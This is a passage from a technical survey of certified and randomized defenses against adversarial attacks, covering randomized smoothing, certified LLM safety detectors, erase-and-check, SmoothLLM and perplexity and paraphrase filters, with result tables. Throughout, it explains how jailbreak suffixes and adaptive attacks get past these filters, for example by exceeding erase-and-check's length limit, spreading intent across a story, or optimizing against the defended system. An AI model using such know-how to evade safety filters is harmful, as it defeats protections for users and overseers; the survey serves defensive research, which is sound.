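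An opponent may place wrong answers anywhere, as long as they fill only 2.3% of the first cloud, and wants them to fill as much of the second cloud as possible. The best spots are those with the highest ratio of probability in the second cloud to probability in the first. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, this ratio depends only on how far a spot lies in the direction of the attack, and it rises steadily in that direction. The opponent therefore fills everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistics, no other placement is better.

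A flat boundary that cuts off 2.3% of the first cloud lies two standard deviations from its center, at a distance of 0.5. If the attack is shorter than 0.5, the center of the second cloud is still on the right side of the boundary. More than half of that cloud is then on the right side too, so the majority answer stays the same.

Real classifiers' mistakes are rarely arranged in the worst possible way, so a smoothed classifier may withstand larger changes than its certificate covers. But Cohen and colleagues proved that p and σ alone cannot justify a larger radius, because the classifier with the flat boundary has the same p and fails just beyond R.

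### The premise that carries the guarantee

This proof does not assume that attacks are fragile. It holds for any function f, even if the attacker knows f, the noise level and the proof. It needs only the second premise of the fragility argument, that the model's answer on the unaltered input is stable under the disturbance. As before, p(δ) is the probability of a right answer after the attacker's change δ and the random disturbance. If p(0) is high, the proof gives a lower bound on p(δ) for every δ within the budget. A secure defense requires this guarantee over the whole budget, and no static or adaptive test could establish it.

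The distributions of Gaussian noise around two nearby images overlap, so the classifier's behavior on one limits its behavior on the other. Random cropping and resizing don't guarantee any such overlap. If an attacker changes every pixel slightly, no crop of the changed image is identical to any crop of the original, so a classifier could be right on every crop of the original and wrong on every crop of the changed image. Stability on ordinary inputs was therefore no evidence that the cropping and padding defenses would withstand EOT, which defeated them.

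Stability under Gaussian noise is also hard to achieve. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every value of an ImageNet picture moves it by an L2 distance of about 97, nearly 200 times the certified distance of 0.5. Classifiers trained only on clean pictures perform poorly on such noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures.

Results in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) suggest how much this training matters. One standard method in the paper uses a different kind of noise and measures distance by adding up the absolute changes. Its certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images it classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.5, this was 10.6% without training on noisy images, about what guessing among ten categories would achieve, and 55.7% with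 it.

### Flat boundaries and pockets again

Cohen and colleagues proved that if a classifier divides its inputs into two categories with a flat boundary, smoothing doesn't change any of its answers, and the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. In the earlier example, the flat boundary is 0.5 from the image, and noise of 0.25 leaves the right category with about 97.7% of the vote, so the certified radius is 0.5. The original classifier f already answered correctly up to that distance.

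For a given f, any gain from smoothing must therefore come from places where the boundary isn't flat, and above all from small pockets of wrong answers. If f has such a pocket only 0.1 from an image, PGD may find it and fool f. But if all the wrong answers around the image, including those in the pocket, make up no more than 2.3% of the noisy copies, the smoothed classifier is right throughout the radius of 0.5. The drawback is that the vote also removes small pockets of right answers. Training on noisy images is a separate source of robustness, because it moves the boundaries of f itself.

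### How much the certificates cover on images

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large neural network, so the system estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning category and another 100,000 to estimate its share. They then calculated the radius from a cautious lower estimate of p, which left at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate for each image. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Sampling also limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies are put in the same category, the lower estimate of p stays slightly below 1, so the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

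The system answers much faster when it doesn't compute a certificate. With 100 copies, an answer took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstains when the vote is too close, and it abstained on 12% of ordinary pictures. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit abstention by moving an image to just inside the certified radius, where the vote may be almost tied. The certificate rules out a wrong majority there, but the system may often abstain.

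Much of the later progress came from making the classifier more stable under noise. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, put a diffusion model in front of an existing image classifier to remove the noise from each copy before classification. The proof works for any function f, so f can be the denoiser and classifier combined, and the same guarantee still holds.

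DiffPure uses nearly the same ingredients, but its robustness was an estimate from attacks, and better attacks kept lowering it. Here the figures come from counting votes on unaltered images, so a better attack can't lower them:

| Certified radius on ImageNet | Cohen and colleagues' smoothing, 2019 | Best other method before diffusion models | With a diffusion model, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
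| 1.0 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% |

The diffusion model helps most at small radii, and at a radius of 3 it does clearly worse than the best earlier method. The comparison also somewhat favors the diffusion model, because the system that uses it had extra training data and the others in the table did not.

Carlini and colleagues removed all the noise in one step, rather than the hundreds a diffusion model takes to generate a picture. Each extra step adds a little new noise, and the model starts to generate details that may belong to another category. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) similarly found that more denoising steps made the result more variable and lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

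Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that in single-step denoising, the diffusion model's estimate of the noise is inaccurate, so the classifier receives pictures unlike those it trained on. They searched for the noise that causes the most harmful errors, much as PGD searches for attacks, and trained the classifier on the results. They report the best certified accuracy so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

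Work in 2026 has mostly made certification faster. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that runs 9 to 12 times as fast as the leading diffusion systems on ImageNet, but those systems still have higher certified accuracy. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports a speedup of nearly ten times over standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy.

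Certified accuracy remains low at large radii. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracies on ImageNet of 32.7% at a radius of 1.5 and 24.8% at a radius of 2. The first figure is higher than every baseline in the paper's comparison, but the 2022 diffusion system had already reached 38.1% and 29.5% at these radii.

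The certified radii are small. A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change 1,000 pixel values by 8 brightness levels each. The usual per-pixel limit of 0.031 allows the same change to every value in the image, which for ImageNet adds up to a distance of about 12. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 is therefore not comparable with the accuracies under attack in the earlier sections. The certificates also don't cover a slight rotation or a one-pixel shift, which can move an image much further than 3.

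### Certificates that count changed tokens

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied the method to text. Their attacks mostly failed against randomized defenses, but they suspected that the randomness had only made successful attacks harder to find. They therefore calculated what the defenses could guarantee.

Text has no equivalent of a small shift in brightness, so they measured an attack by the number of tokens it replaces. The noise also replaces tokens, either masking each token with a fixed probability or swapping it for a random one. They smoothed a safety detector, a language model instructed to decide whether a request is harmful. The smoothed score is the share of a prompt's noisy copies that the detector flags, and the system rejects the prompt if this share reaches a threshold.

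The bound comes from a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with the best selection of items. Each item is a noisy version of the prompt. Its weight is the probability that noise produces it from the original prompt, and its value is the probability that noise produces it from the attacked prompt. Among all sets of versions whose weights add up to the score measured on the original prompt, the least favorable detector flags the set with the lowest total value. That total is the lowest score the attacked prompt can have. The set is found by sorting the versions by the ratio of value to weight and taking those with the lowest ratios first. This is the same argument as the one about the two clouds, and with Gaussian noise it gives Cohen and colleagues' formula.

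With masking, the calculation becomes very simple. Suppose that the attacker replaces d tokens and that noise masks each token with probability β. If any of the d positions stays visible, it shows either the original token or the attacker's, so only one of the two prompts could have produced that noisy version. If all d positions are masked, which happens with probability βᵈ, both prompts produce the same versions equally often. In the worst case, everything the detector flagged in the first situation is lost, so

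score after the attack ≥ score before the attack − (1 − βᵈ).

With 90% masking, a score of 0.99 on the original prompt and a threshold of 0.5, the guarantee covers six changed tokens but not seven:

- For d = 6, βᵈ is 0.531, and the score stays at or above 0.99 − 0.469 = 0.521.
- For d = 7, βᵈ is 0.478, and the lower bound is 0.99 − 0.522 = 0.468.

The guarantee again requires only stability on the unaltered prompt, whereas SmoothLLM's formula assumes that attacks fail after a certain number of character changes. But stability is a demanding requirement here, because a detector would have to recognize 99% of the noisy copies as harmful after seeing, on average, one token in ten.

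### What a radius of two tokens means

In practice, Chen and colleagues used far less noise and a far lower threshold. They tested 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with a million noisy copies of each. A detector built on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens with random replacement of 10% of the tokens, and 2.00 with masking.

The threshold was 0.000046, so the system has to reject a prompt if the detector flags one noisy copy in about 22,000. The threshold had to be this low because, with 10% masking, the guaranteed score falls tenfold with each changed token. Even if the detector flags every noisy copy of the original prompt, the guaranteed score is only 0.1 after one changed token, 0.0001 after four and 0.00001 after five. The threshold lies between the last two values, so no masking certificate at this noise level can exceed four tokens.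 When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 in a representative set of tests, the average radius fell to zero.

A low threshold also enlarges the radius for images. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the radius for any threshold τ as σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). In the earlier example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 increases the radius from 0.5 to 1.08 without changing the model.

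A low threshold risks false alarms. The system should reject a harmless prompt if the detector mistakes more than one in 22,000 of its noisy copies for a harmful prompt. Chen and colleagues set the threshold using one collection of harmless prompts, and they note that this does not measure the false-alarm rate in general. The certificates therefore show that the system will keep rejecting slightly altered harmful requests, but not how many harmless requests it will also reject.

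For short requests, a certified radius of two tokens is close to the useful maximum, because a harmful request may depend on just two words, such as an action and its target, and replacing both can make it harmless. Chen and colleagues judged how many tokens an attacker could replace in each request with the harmful meaning sure to remain, and the average was 2.12. When they repeated each request five times, the average rose to 14.60, but the certified radius for a Llama 3 detector reached only 6.84. The noise is applied to all tokens alike, so in a longer prompt there are more chances for it to destroy the words that matter.

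They also tested a setting meant to resemble adversarial suffixes. They left the first ten tokens of each request untouched, added padding to the end and applied 25% noise to everything after those ten tokens. With random replacement, a Llama-3-8B detector had an average certified radius of 6.41 tokens. The radius is measured in replaced tokens within the padded text, so it doesn't mean that the system withstands every six-token suffix. The suffixes in the paper's own attacks had 20 tokens.

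In this setting, more noise increases the certified radius, which becomes infinite when the noise destroys everything after the tenth token. The detector then decides from the first ten tokens alone, so nothing the attacker adds later can change its decision. But a short addition can change what a request means, and such a detector would also miss that change. A large certified radius therefore doesn't show that a detector is good unless it also judges ordinary prompts well.

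The certificates cover only replacements, not insertions or deletions. This is a serious gap because inserting one word at the beginning shifts every later token by a position, so a position-by-position comparison counts nearly all of them as changed. A fluent jailbreak that rewrites the whole request is also far outside the certified radius. The certificates apply only to the detector, not to the complete system around it.

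Models that read both text and pictures raise a further problem, because a harmless picture and a harmless caption can be harmful in combination. Delattre and colleagues proved that separate certificates for the text and the picture don't together certify the pair. A change to the text and a change to the picture may each lower the detector's score but leave it above the threshold, while both changes together can bring it below. They derived a joint certificate that accounts for changes to both.

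### Erase-and-check

An adversarial suffix leaves the original request intact, so a defender can try to remove the addition. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, built a defense on this idea, called erase-and-check:

1. Run a safety filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again.
3. Continue until d tokens are gone.
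4. Reject the prompt if the filter flagged any version.

If the attacker's suffix has at most d tokens, one of the versions is exactly the original harmful request, so the system rejects the attacked prompt whenever the filter recognizes that request as harmful. This holds for every suffix within the limit, fragile or not. The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests, and measuring it requires no attacks. The rate was 92% for a filter based on Llama 2. A small classifier trained for the task detected all 120 test requests.

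The filter itself may be easy to fool. Kumar and colleagues attacked the small classifier directly with an adapted version of GCG, and suffixes of only 12 tokens reduced its detection rate from 100% to 0%. Erase-and-check with the same classifier still has a certified rate of 100% against these suffixes, because it also runs the classifier on the request without them.

Erase-and-check rejects a prompt after a single flag, whereas smoothing takes a majority vote. With a vote, most of the erased versions would have to be recognizable as harmful, and Kumar and colleagues proved that this could cover suffixes of at most half the length. Rejecting after one flag works because the defender cares about only one kind of error, a harmful prompt that passes as safe. An attacker has little reason to make a safe prompt look harmful.

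But every additional version is another chance for a false alarm. For example, a question about building a bomb shelter can look harmful without its last word. To reduce such errors, Kumar and colleagues included shortened versions of safe prompts in the small classifier's training. When they erased up to 20 tokens, the system accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with the small classifier. But ChatGPT had written these prompts, on subjects such as solar energy and the life of Marie Curie, so the results are little evidence of how the system handles harmless questions that sound dangerous.

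The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a suffix, it grows in proportion to d. If the attacker can insert one block anywhere in a prompt of n tokens, it grows with n × d. If the added tokens can be scattered throughout the prompt, it grows with nᵈ. In that last case, the small classifier needed 0.32 seconds per prompt to cover two added tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. Kumar and colleagues tested faster versions that check only some of the possibilities. One detected more than 90% of GCG's attacks with 30% of the checks. However, it has no guarantee, and the attacks had targeted only the filter.

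The most obvious way around the guarantee is to exceed its length limit. Once an attacker adds d + 1 tokens, the original request is no longer among the versions that the filter checks. The defender can raise d, but this takes more computation and creates more opportunities for false alarms, while the attacker can lengthen the suffix with little effort.

The guarantee also requires the plain harmful request to be somewhere in the prompt. In a semantic jailbreak, the harmful intent may be spread over a whole story, so no erasure leaves a request the filter would recognize. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested this with 100 publicly circulating jailbreaks on six open models. The average attack success rate was 13.33% without a defense and 13.16% with erase-and-check. The rate with erase-and-check was the same whether the system erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of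 the prompt.

The results behind these averages varied widely between models. Without a defense, four of the six models refused every prompt, so the other two accounted for all the successes. With erase-and-check, the success rate fell on both of these models but rose from 0 to 11% on one of the others. A filter that can only block prompts shouldn't make a model more compliant, so part of the variation probably comes from chance or from how the test was run and the responses were judged. The identical results at all three depths are better evidence that erasing more text doesn't uncover a recognizable request in such prompts.

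## Random character changes as a defense for language models

The certificates for text protect only a safety detector, whereas SmoothLLM acts on the chat model's own answers. It borrows the use of noisy copies and a majority vote from randomized smoothing, but it relies on attacks being fragile. A few random typing errors break most adversarial suffixes, while a good language model can still understand the request.

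### How the vote works

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, describe a wrapper that needs neither retraining nor access to the model's weights:

1. Make N copies of the prompt, and change a share q of the characters in each copy at random.
2. Run the language model on every copy.
3. Let an automatic judge decide whether each response is a jailbreak.
4. Take a vote. The verdict is "jailbreak" if more than half of the responses are jailbreaks, and "safe" otherwise, so a tie counts as safe.
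5. Return a randomly chosen response that agrees with the verdict.

Three kinds of change were tested. A swap replaces characters at scattered positions with random ones, an insertion adds random characters at scattered positions, and a patch replaces one unbroken stretch of text. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defender doesn't know whether it contains a suffix or where the suffix begins.

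In the last step, the system returns a harmful response when the verdict is "jailbreak" because of how the judge worked in the GCG tests. The judge only checked for phrases typical of refusals, such as apologies, and counted every response without one as a jailbreak, including helpful answers to harmless questions. With this judge, the vote decides between refusing and answering, and the system has to return an answer when most copies receive one, or it would refuse ordinary users too.

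### The evidence that suffixes are fragile

In tests by Robey and colleagues, GCG's suffixes succeeded on 98% of requests against Vicuna and about 51% against Llama 2. With q at 10%, some kinds of change cut both rates to below 1%. These were insertions and patches according to the paper's text, but swaps according to the figure's caption. Patches are the least likely candidate, because other results in the paper show that with two copies and the same q, the attack still succeeded on 39.8% of requests against Vicuna with patches, compared with 19.1% with insertions and 13.9% with swaps.

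These numbers also cast doubt on how fragile a suffix is in a single copy. A tie counts as safe, so an attack on two copies succeeds only if both jailbreak the model. A single copy must do so at least as often, so its success rate with swaps was at least 13.9%, far above 1%. According to an appendix, the data behind the figure came from runs of the complete defense with 2 to 10 copies. If so, the vote probably accounts for part of the drop.

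With swaps and more than six copies, the complete defense kept GCG's success rate below 1% on both models. Suffixes made on Vicuna had also worked on 28.7% of requests against GPT-3.5 and 24.9% against PaLM 2, and SmoothLLM brought these rates below 1% as well. However, for their main comparison, Robey and colleagues tried many combinations of N and q and reported the best one for each model, which makes the defense look somewhat better. More importantly, all of these suffixes came from searches against undefended models, so the tests were static.

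The defense was less effective against PAIR's fluent jailbreaks. With ten copies and q at 5%, it cut PAIR's success rate from 82% to 47% on Vicuna, from 50% to 25% on GPT-4 and from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5.

### What the typing errors cost ordinary users

The model never sees a clean copy of the prompt, so harmless questions arrive garbled too. Robey and colleagues measured the effect on PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about everyday objects. In this table, the attack columns are for two copies with q at 10%, and the PIQA columns are for 20 copies with q at 5%:

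| Kind of change | GCG success on Vicuna | GCG success on Llama 2 | PIQA score of Vicuna | PIQA score of Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 52.0% | 77.4% | 76.7% |
| Patch | 39.8% | 11.0% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| Swap | 13.9% | 3.1% | 66.1% | 64.3% |

Swaps did the most damage to both the attacks and the ordinary answers. Gao and colleagues found the same tension in image preprocessing.

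The losses are more significant when the scores are compared with guessing. PIQA offers two answers per question, so guessing gives 50%. With patches, Llama 2 lost about a quarter of its lead over guessing, and with swaps it lost nearly half. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four options each, swaps lowered Llama 2's score from 33.8% to 24.8%, which is no better than guessing. Robey and colleagues describe the scores on this test as particularly close to those of the undefended model. They are close in percentage points, but the undefended model scored only about nine points above guessing. These scores are for q at 5%, and performance falls further as q rises.

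Heavy changes also inflated the measured success rate of attacks. With q at 20%, the model often replied that the prompt was a series of unrelated words, and the judge counted these replies as jailbreaks because they contained no refusal phrase.

Robey and colleagues propose a variant to avoid the loss on ordinary tasks. Its verdict is "jailbreak" only if all N responses are jailbreaks, and the system can answer the unaltered prompt. As printed, the rule has the system answer the unaltered prompt when the verdict is "safe". That can't be right, because the system would then run the intact attack whenever the random changes had broken it in the copies. With a judge that looks for refusals, the opposite rule would make sense, with the system answering the original prompt if every copy gets an answer and refusing otherwise. SmoothLLM would then work as a detector, much like feature squeezing.

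The variant reportedly performed as well as the undefended model on a test of following instructions. PAIR still succeeded on 43% of requests against Vicuna with the variant, compared with 47% with the standard version. If the variant did require all ten copies to get an answer, PAIR's successful prompts must have survived nearly every set of random changes.

### A guarantee that depends on the attack

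Robey and colleagues also derived a formula for the probability that SmoothLLM stops an attack. The formula assumes that the suffix is what they call k-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and works if fewer do.

Let α be the probability that a randomly changed copy is safe. The defense succeeds if at least half of the N copies are safe, which has the probability

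Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The formula also gives the chance of getting at least N/2 heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α.

With N = 10 and α = 0.8, the defense succeeds 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.3, it succeeds only 15% of the time, half as often as with a single changed copy. Raising N to 20 lowers this to 5%. Because the defense decides by vote, adding copies protects the model only if most of them break the attack.

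For a k-unstable suffix, α is the probability that the random changes alter at least k of its characters. Suppose that the prompt has m characters, that m_S of them belong to the suffix, and that the defense swaps M = q · m characters, rounded down. The probability that exactly i of the swaps fall in the suffix is

C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

Adding up these probabilities for all i from k upward gives α, except for a small correction because a random replacement sometimes equals the old character. (The original paper prints M instead of m_S in the first factor, which is a mistake.)

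The prompts that GCG produced for Llama 2 had 168 characters on average, about 96 of them in the suffix. For a prompt of this size and ten copies, the formula gives:

| Share of characters changed (q) | Changes needed to break the suffix (k) | Chance that one copy is safe (α) | Chance that the defense succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.99 | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5 | 0.51 | 66% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.41 | 39% |

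The defender chooses q and N, but the attacker chooses the suffix, which determines k. With q at 10%, the defense changes 16 of the 168 characters. If the suffix can withstand 16 changes, α is zero and the formula gives no guarantee.

Unlike the certificates of randomized smoothing, this formula assumes that character changes break attacks, which is the premise that most needs proof. The formula is still useful for choosing N and q against suffixes whose k is known, but it can't show that an attacker will fail to find a suffix that withstands more character changes.

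Guarantees without this assumption are much weaker. When Chen and colleagues certified safety detectors using SmoothLLM's character changes, the average certified radius was between 2.25 and 3.84 characters, depending on the detector.

The formula is also not useful for fluent jailbreaks, whose effect doesn't depend on a short, exact string. Pratap and colleagues point out that α is then close to zero and the vote follows the undefended model. In their tests, the average attack success rate was 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.3% without a defense.

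### Attacks that weaken gradually

The definition of k-unstable implies a sudden change, in which the attack works with k − 1 altered characters and never works with k. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on Llama 2 and Vicuna. They made attacks with GCG and PAIR, changed different numbers of characters and measured how often the attacks still worked. Success declined gradually. The results fitted a curve of the form

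success rate after i changes ≈ a · e⁻ᵇⁱ + c,

where b sets the speed of the decline and c is a floor that remains however many characters change.

For GCG against Llama 2, the curve for swaps has a = 0.292, b = 0.376 and c = 0.013, so the attack's success rate is about 4% after six changes and levels off at 1.3%. Patches reduced the success rate less, to about 13% after six changes, with a floor of 4.3%. PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly than GCG's and had a higher floor. Kumarappan and Mehrotra attribute this to PAIR's reliance on meaning instead of exact characters.

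They explain the curve's shape by supposing that a suffix depends on a few critical characters. If each change has the same independent chance of hitting one of them, the probability of missing them all shrinks by a constant factor with every change. For swaps on Llama 2, b = 0.376 corresponds to a 31% chance that a single change breaks the attack.

They then weaken the assumption. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if it jailbreaks the model with probability at most ε once the defense has changed at least k of its characters. The probability that a copy is safe then has the lower bound

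α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(at least k characters of the suffix change).

Setting ε to zero essentially restores the original assumption. In one worked example, an organization wants the defense to succeed at least 95% of the time. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defense changes 10% of the prompt's characters. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, each copy has at least about a 93% chance of being safe, so a vote among ten copies succeeds more than 99.9% of the time.

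The original assumption that attacks always fail after k changes is too optimistic, although Kumarappan and Mehrotra call it overly conservative. It makes the promised protection too high, and allowing for an ε above zero lowers that protection.

Their version has a similar problem, because the bound needs an ε for the particular suffix the system faces, while the fitted curve is an average over many suffixes. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every suffix survives in 5% of its copies. A vote among ten copies would then let through about three attacks in a million. It could also mean that 5% of the suffixes survive in all their copies and the rest in none, in which case the vote would let through 5% of the attacks. Both cases give the same average, and the floor in the data may well reflect some suffixes that are much sturdier than others. An attacker who can test suffixes against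 a copy of the defense would keep the sturdy ones.

The measured attacks were also made without the defense in mind. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the random changes, and they advise measuring a, b and c again for each combination of model and attack. But a defender can measure these values only for attacks that already exist.

### Attacks designed for SmoothLLM

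Robey and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about the defense. They proved that SmoothLLM is not differentiable, because it samples at random and takes a vote, and concluded that GCG cannot attack it directly. That conclusion covers only one search method, and BPDA defeated JPEG compression even though it isn't usefully differentiable either.

They then looked for a differentiable stand-in for the defense. The obvious choice, EOT over many changed copies, failed because changing a few characters can change the number of tokens, so the gradients from different copies don't line up. They therefore replaced random tokens in the suffix instead of random characters in the whole prompt. Suffixes optimized against this stand-in worked no better than ordinary ones against the real defense with ten copies.

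The result is weak evidence of robustness. Replacing a token disturbs a suffix differently from changing a character, so a suffix that survives one may not survive the other. The search also didn't use feedback from the real defense, and the same flaw had made an attack on PixelDefend fail.

Chen and colleagues ran a stronger test, using a white-box attack that adds a 20-token suffix and scores each candidate on the complete defended system, for up to 500 steps. The attack doesn't use gradients, so it can be used even though SmoothLLM has been proven not to be differentiable. In a side experiment on Llama 3 with a gibberish filter, the attack with 100 steps succeeded on 88% of requests when it targeted the whole system, but on only 8% when it targeted the model alone.

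They tested seven defenses on 50 harmful requests and counted a response as robust if it contained a refusal phrase. For Llama 2, the share of robust responses was:

| Defense | Suffix made without the defense | Suffix made against the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Filter against gibberish | 70% | 0% |
| Examples of refusals added to the prompt | 94% | 0% |
| Reminder to behave responsibly | 100% | 0% |
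| Optimized protective text | 98% | 2% |
| Random token replacement | 100% | 86% |
| Random token masking | 100% | 88% |
| SmoothLLM | not in this comparison | 68% |

The first four defenses, which involve no randomness, all fell to 0% on Vicuna and Llama 3. SmoothLLM kept 62% on Vicuna and 64% on Llama 3. The two other randomized defenses, which used a text diffusion model to repair the perturbed prompt, kept at least 80% on every model.

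The informed attacker beat SmoothLLM on 32 to 38% of requests, compared with less than 1% for GCG in the original tests. The two sets of tests used different models and settings, and a judge that looks for refusal phrases may again have counted some confused replies as successes. Still, the original figure is clearly a poor estimate of how often an informed attacker can succeed.

The remaining 62 to 68% could be real robustness, if no single suffix works against most of the random changes. Alternatively, such suffixes may exist but the search failed to find them. If the score of the same suffix varies more between random draws than scores vary between different suffixes, the search often keeps a suffix that scored well by chance and discards a better one.

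Chen and colleagues favor the second explanation. They argue that a 20-token suffix can change the meaning of a request, for instance by asking the model to explain why the request is dangerous. A safety detector may then classify the whole prompt as harmless, so it can't be robust to suffixes of this length. Yet randomized defenses still had a measured robustness of over 60% against the attack, so they conclude that the attack must have missed many suffixes that work.

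This argument applies better to detectors than to SmoothLLM. If a suffix turns a harmful request into a harmless one, the chat model gives a harmless answer and the attacker gains nothing. So the argument doesn't show that some suffix can make the defended chat model produce harmful content. A better reason for suspicion is that many randomized image defenses looked robust until someone found a stronger search. The certificates don't settle which explanation is right, because a guarantee covering a few characters is compatible with both.

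A later attack almost completely overcame SmoothLLM on one model, Llama 3 8B. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a white-box search run with SmoothLLM in place, using six copies and q at 10%. With a budget of 30 rounds, the search succeeded on 99% of requests against this model, on which SmoothLLM had kept 64% in the earlier test. It succeeded on 100% without the defense. Four older attacks succeeded on 1 to 3% against the defended model. A language model judged the responses for harmfulness, relevance and usefulness, so confused replies are unlikely to explain the result.

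Xiu and colleagues counted a request as broken if any response during the search met their criterion, so the 99% is not the chance of success on a single try. If each of 30 rounds had an independent 14% chance of success, about 99% of requests would be broken at some point. The result shows that SmoothLLM gives almost no protection on this model against a white-box attacker who can keep trying, but a single submission might fail much more often. Still, the defended system produced harmful answers to nearly every request, so Chen and colleagues were right, at least for this model, to suspect that their own search had missed working suffixes.

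The suffixes in this attack were short and fluent, averaging about three tokens on the undefended Llama 3, compared with 20 for the older attacks. Xiu and colleagues say the suffixes survived because random changes hit a short phrase less often and a reader can still understand it with a typing error. The second reason probably matters more. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, a 12-character phrase stays intact in only about 28% of the copies. An answer wins the vote only if at least four of the six copies get one, so the phrase must often have worked even with an error in it.

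## Paraphrase, fluency filters and attacks in plain language

The phrases that defeated SmoothLLM on Llama 3 were short and fluent, but most earlier optimized suffixes were gibberish. Several defenses rely on attacks being gibberish. Some reject text that doesn't look like normal language, and others rewrite every prompt in normal language before the model answers it.

### Measuring how odd a text is

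A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how poorly it predicted the tokens that actually came. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ]),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50, as if the model had chosen among 50 equally likely tokens each time.

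*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which a typing error raises a sentence's perplexity far more than reversing its meaning does. GPT-2, an early language model, assigns "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237 and "This film is goodd" 1,045.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used this score to detect adversarial suffixes. Nearly 90% of the GCG strings they measured had a perplexity above 1,000. A threshold alone caught too many ordinary prompts, so they added a small classifier that also uses prompt length. The misspelled film review shows how such false alarms arise. But *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different models aren't comparable.

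A long prompt can hide a short suffix from a perplexity filter. If 80 tokens have a perplexity of 50 and the next 20 have a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 126. A filter can avoid this by scoring short windows of the text separately.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of filter on five open models. They set each threshold at the highest score of any plain request in AdvBench. The filters caught nearly all of GCG's suffixes, but the whole-prompt filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions on average, and the filter with ten-token windows flagged 9%. Jain and colleagues considered these too many prompts to reject outright and suggested passing flagged prompts to another defense.

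Jain and colleagues then added perplexity to GCG's objective. With a small weight on perplexity, the attack almost always got past the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% of its suffixes got past the windowed one. With a larger weight, the suffixes no longer jailbroke the model. Image attacks can usually meet two objectives at once easily, so Jain and colleagues suggested that filters might work better for text than for images. They left open whether stronger searches would change this. In early 2024, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* still described perplexity filters and paraphrasing as hard for gradient-based attacks to bypass.

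The difficulty was in the search. Chen and colleagues later beat a gibberish filter on every request they tried, using a white-box attack that uses no gradients. Attacks that are fluent from the start don't need to adapt. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) report in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* that a perplexity filter reduced GCG's success rate to 0% on three open models, but reduced PAIR's on Vicuna only from 98% to 96%.

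Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, note that fluent optimized suffixes can match the whole-prompt perplexity of ordinary text. Their detector tracks how uncertain the model is about each next token and adds up the increases over a baseline taken from the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions. A sustained rise triggers an alarm, while an isolated spike soon drops out of the total. This suits suffixes, which start at a definite point in the prompt, but a jailbreak written by a person in one consistent style may produce no such change.

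### Rewriting the prompt

Jain and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt before the target model saw it. They expected a paraphrase to keep an ordinary instruction intact but to lose the exact tokens of a suffix. The attack success rates were:

| Model | GCG suffix | GCG suffix, paraphrased | Plain request without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
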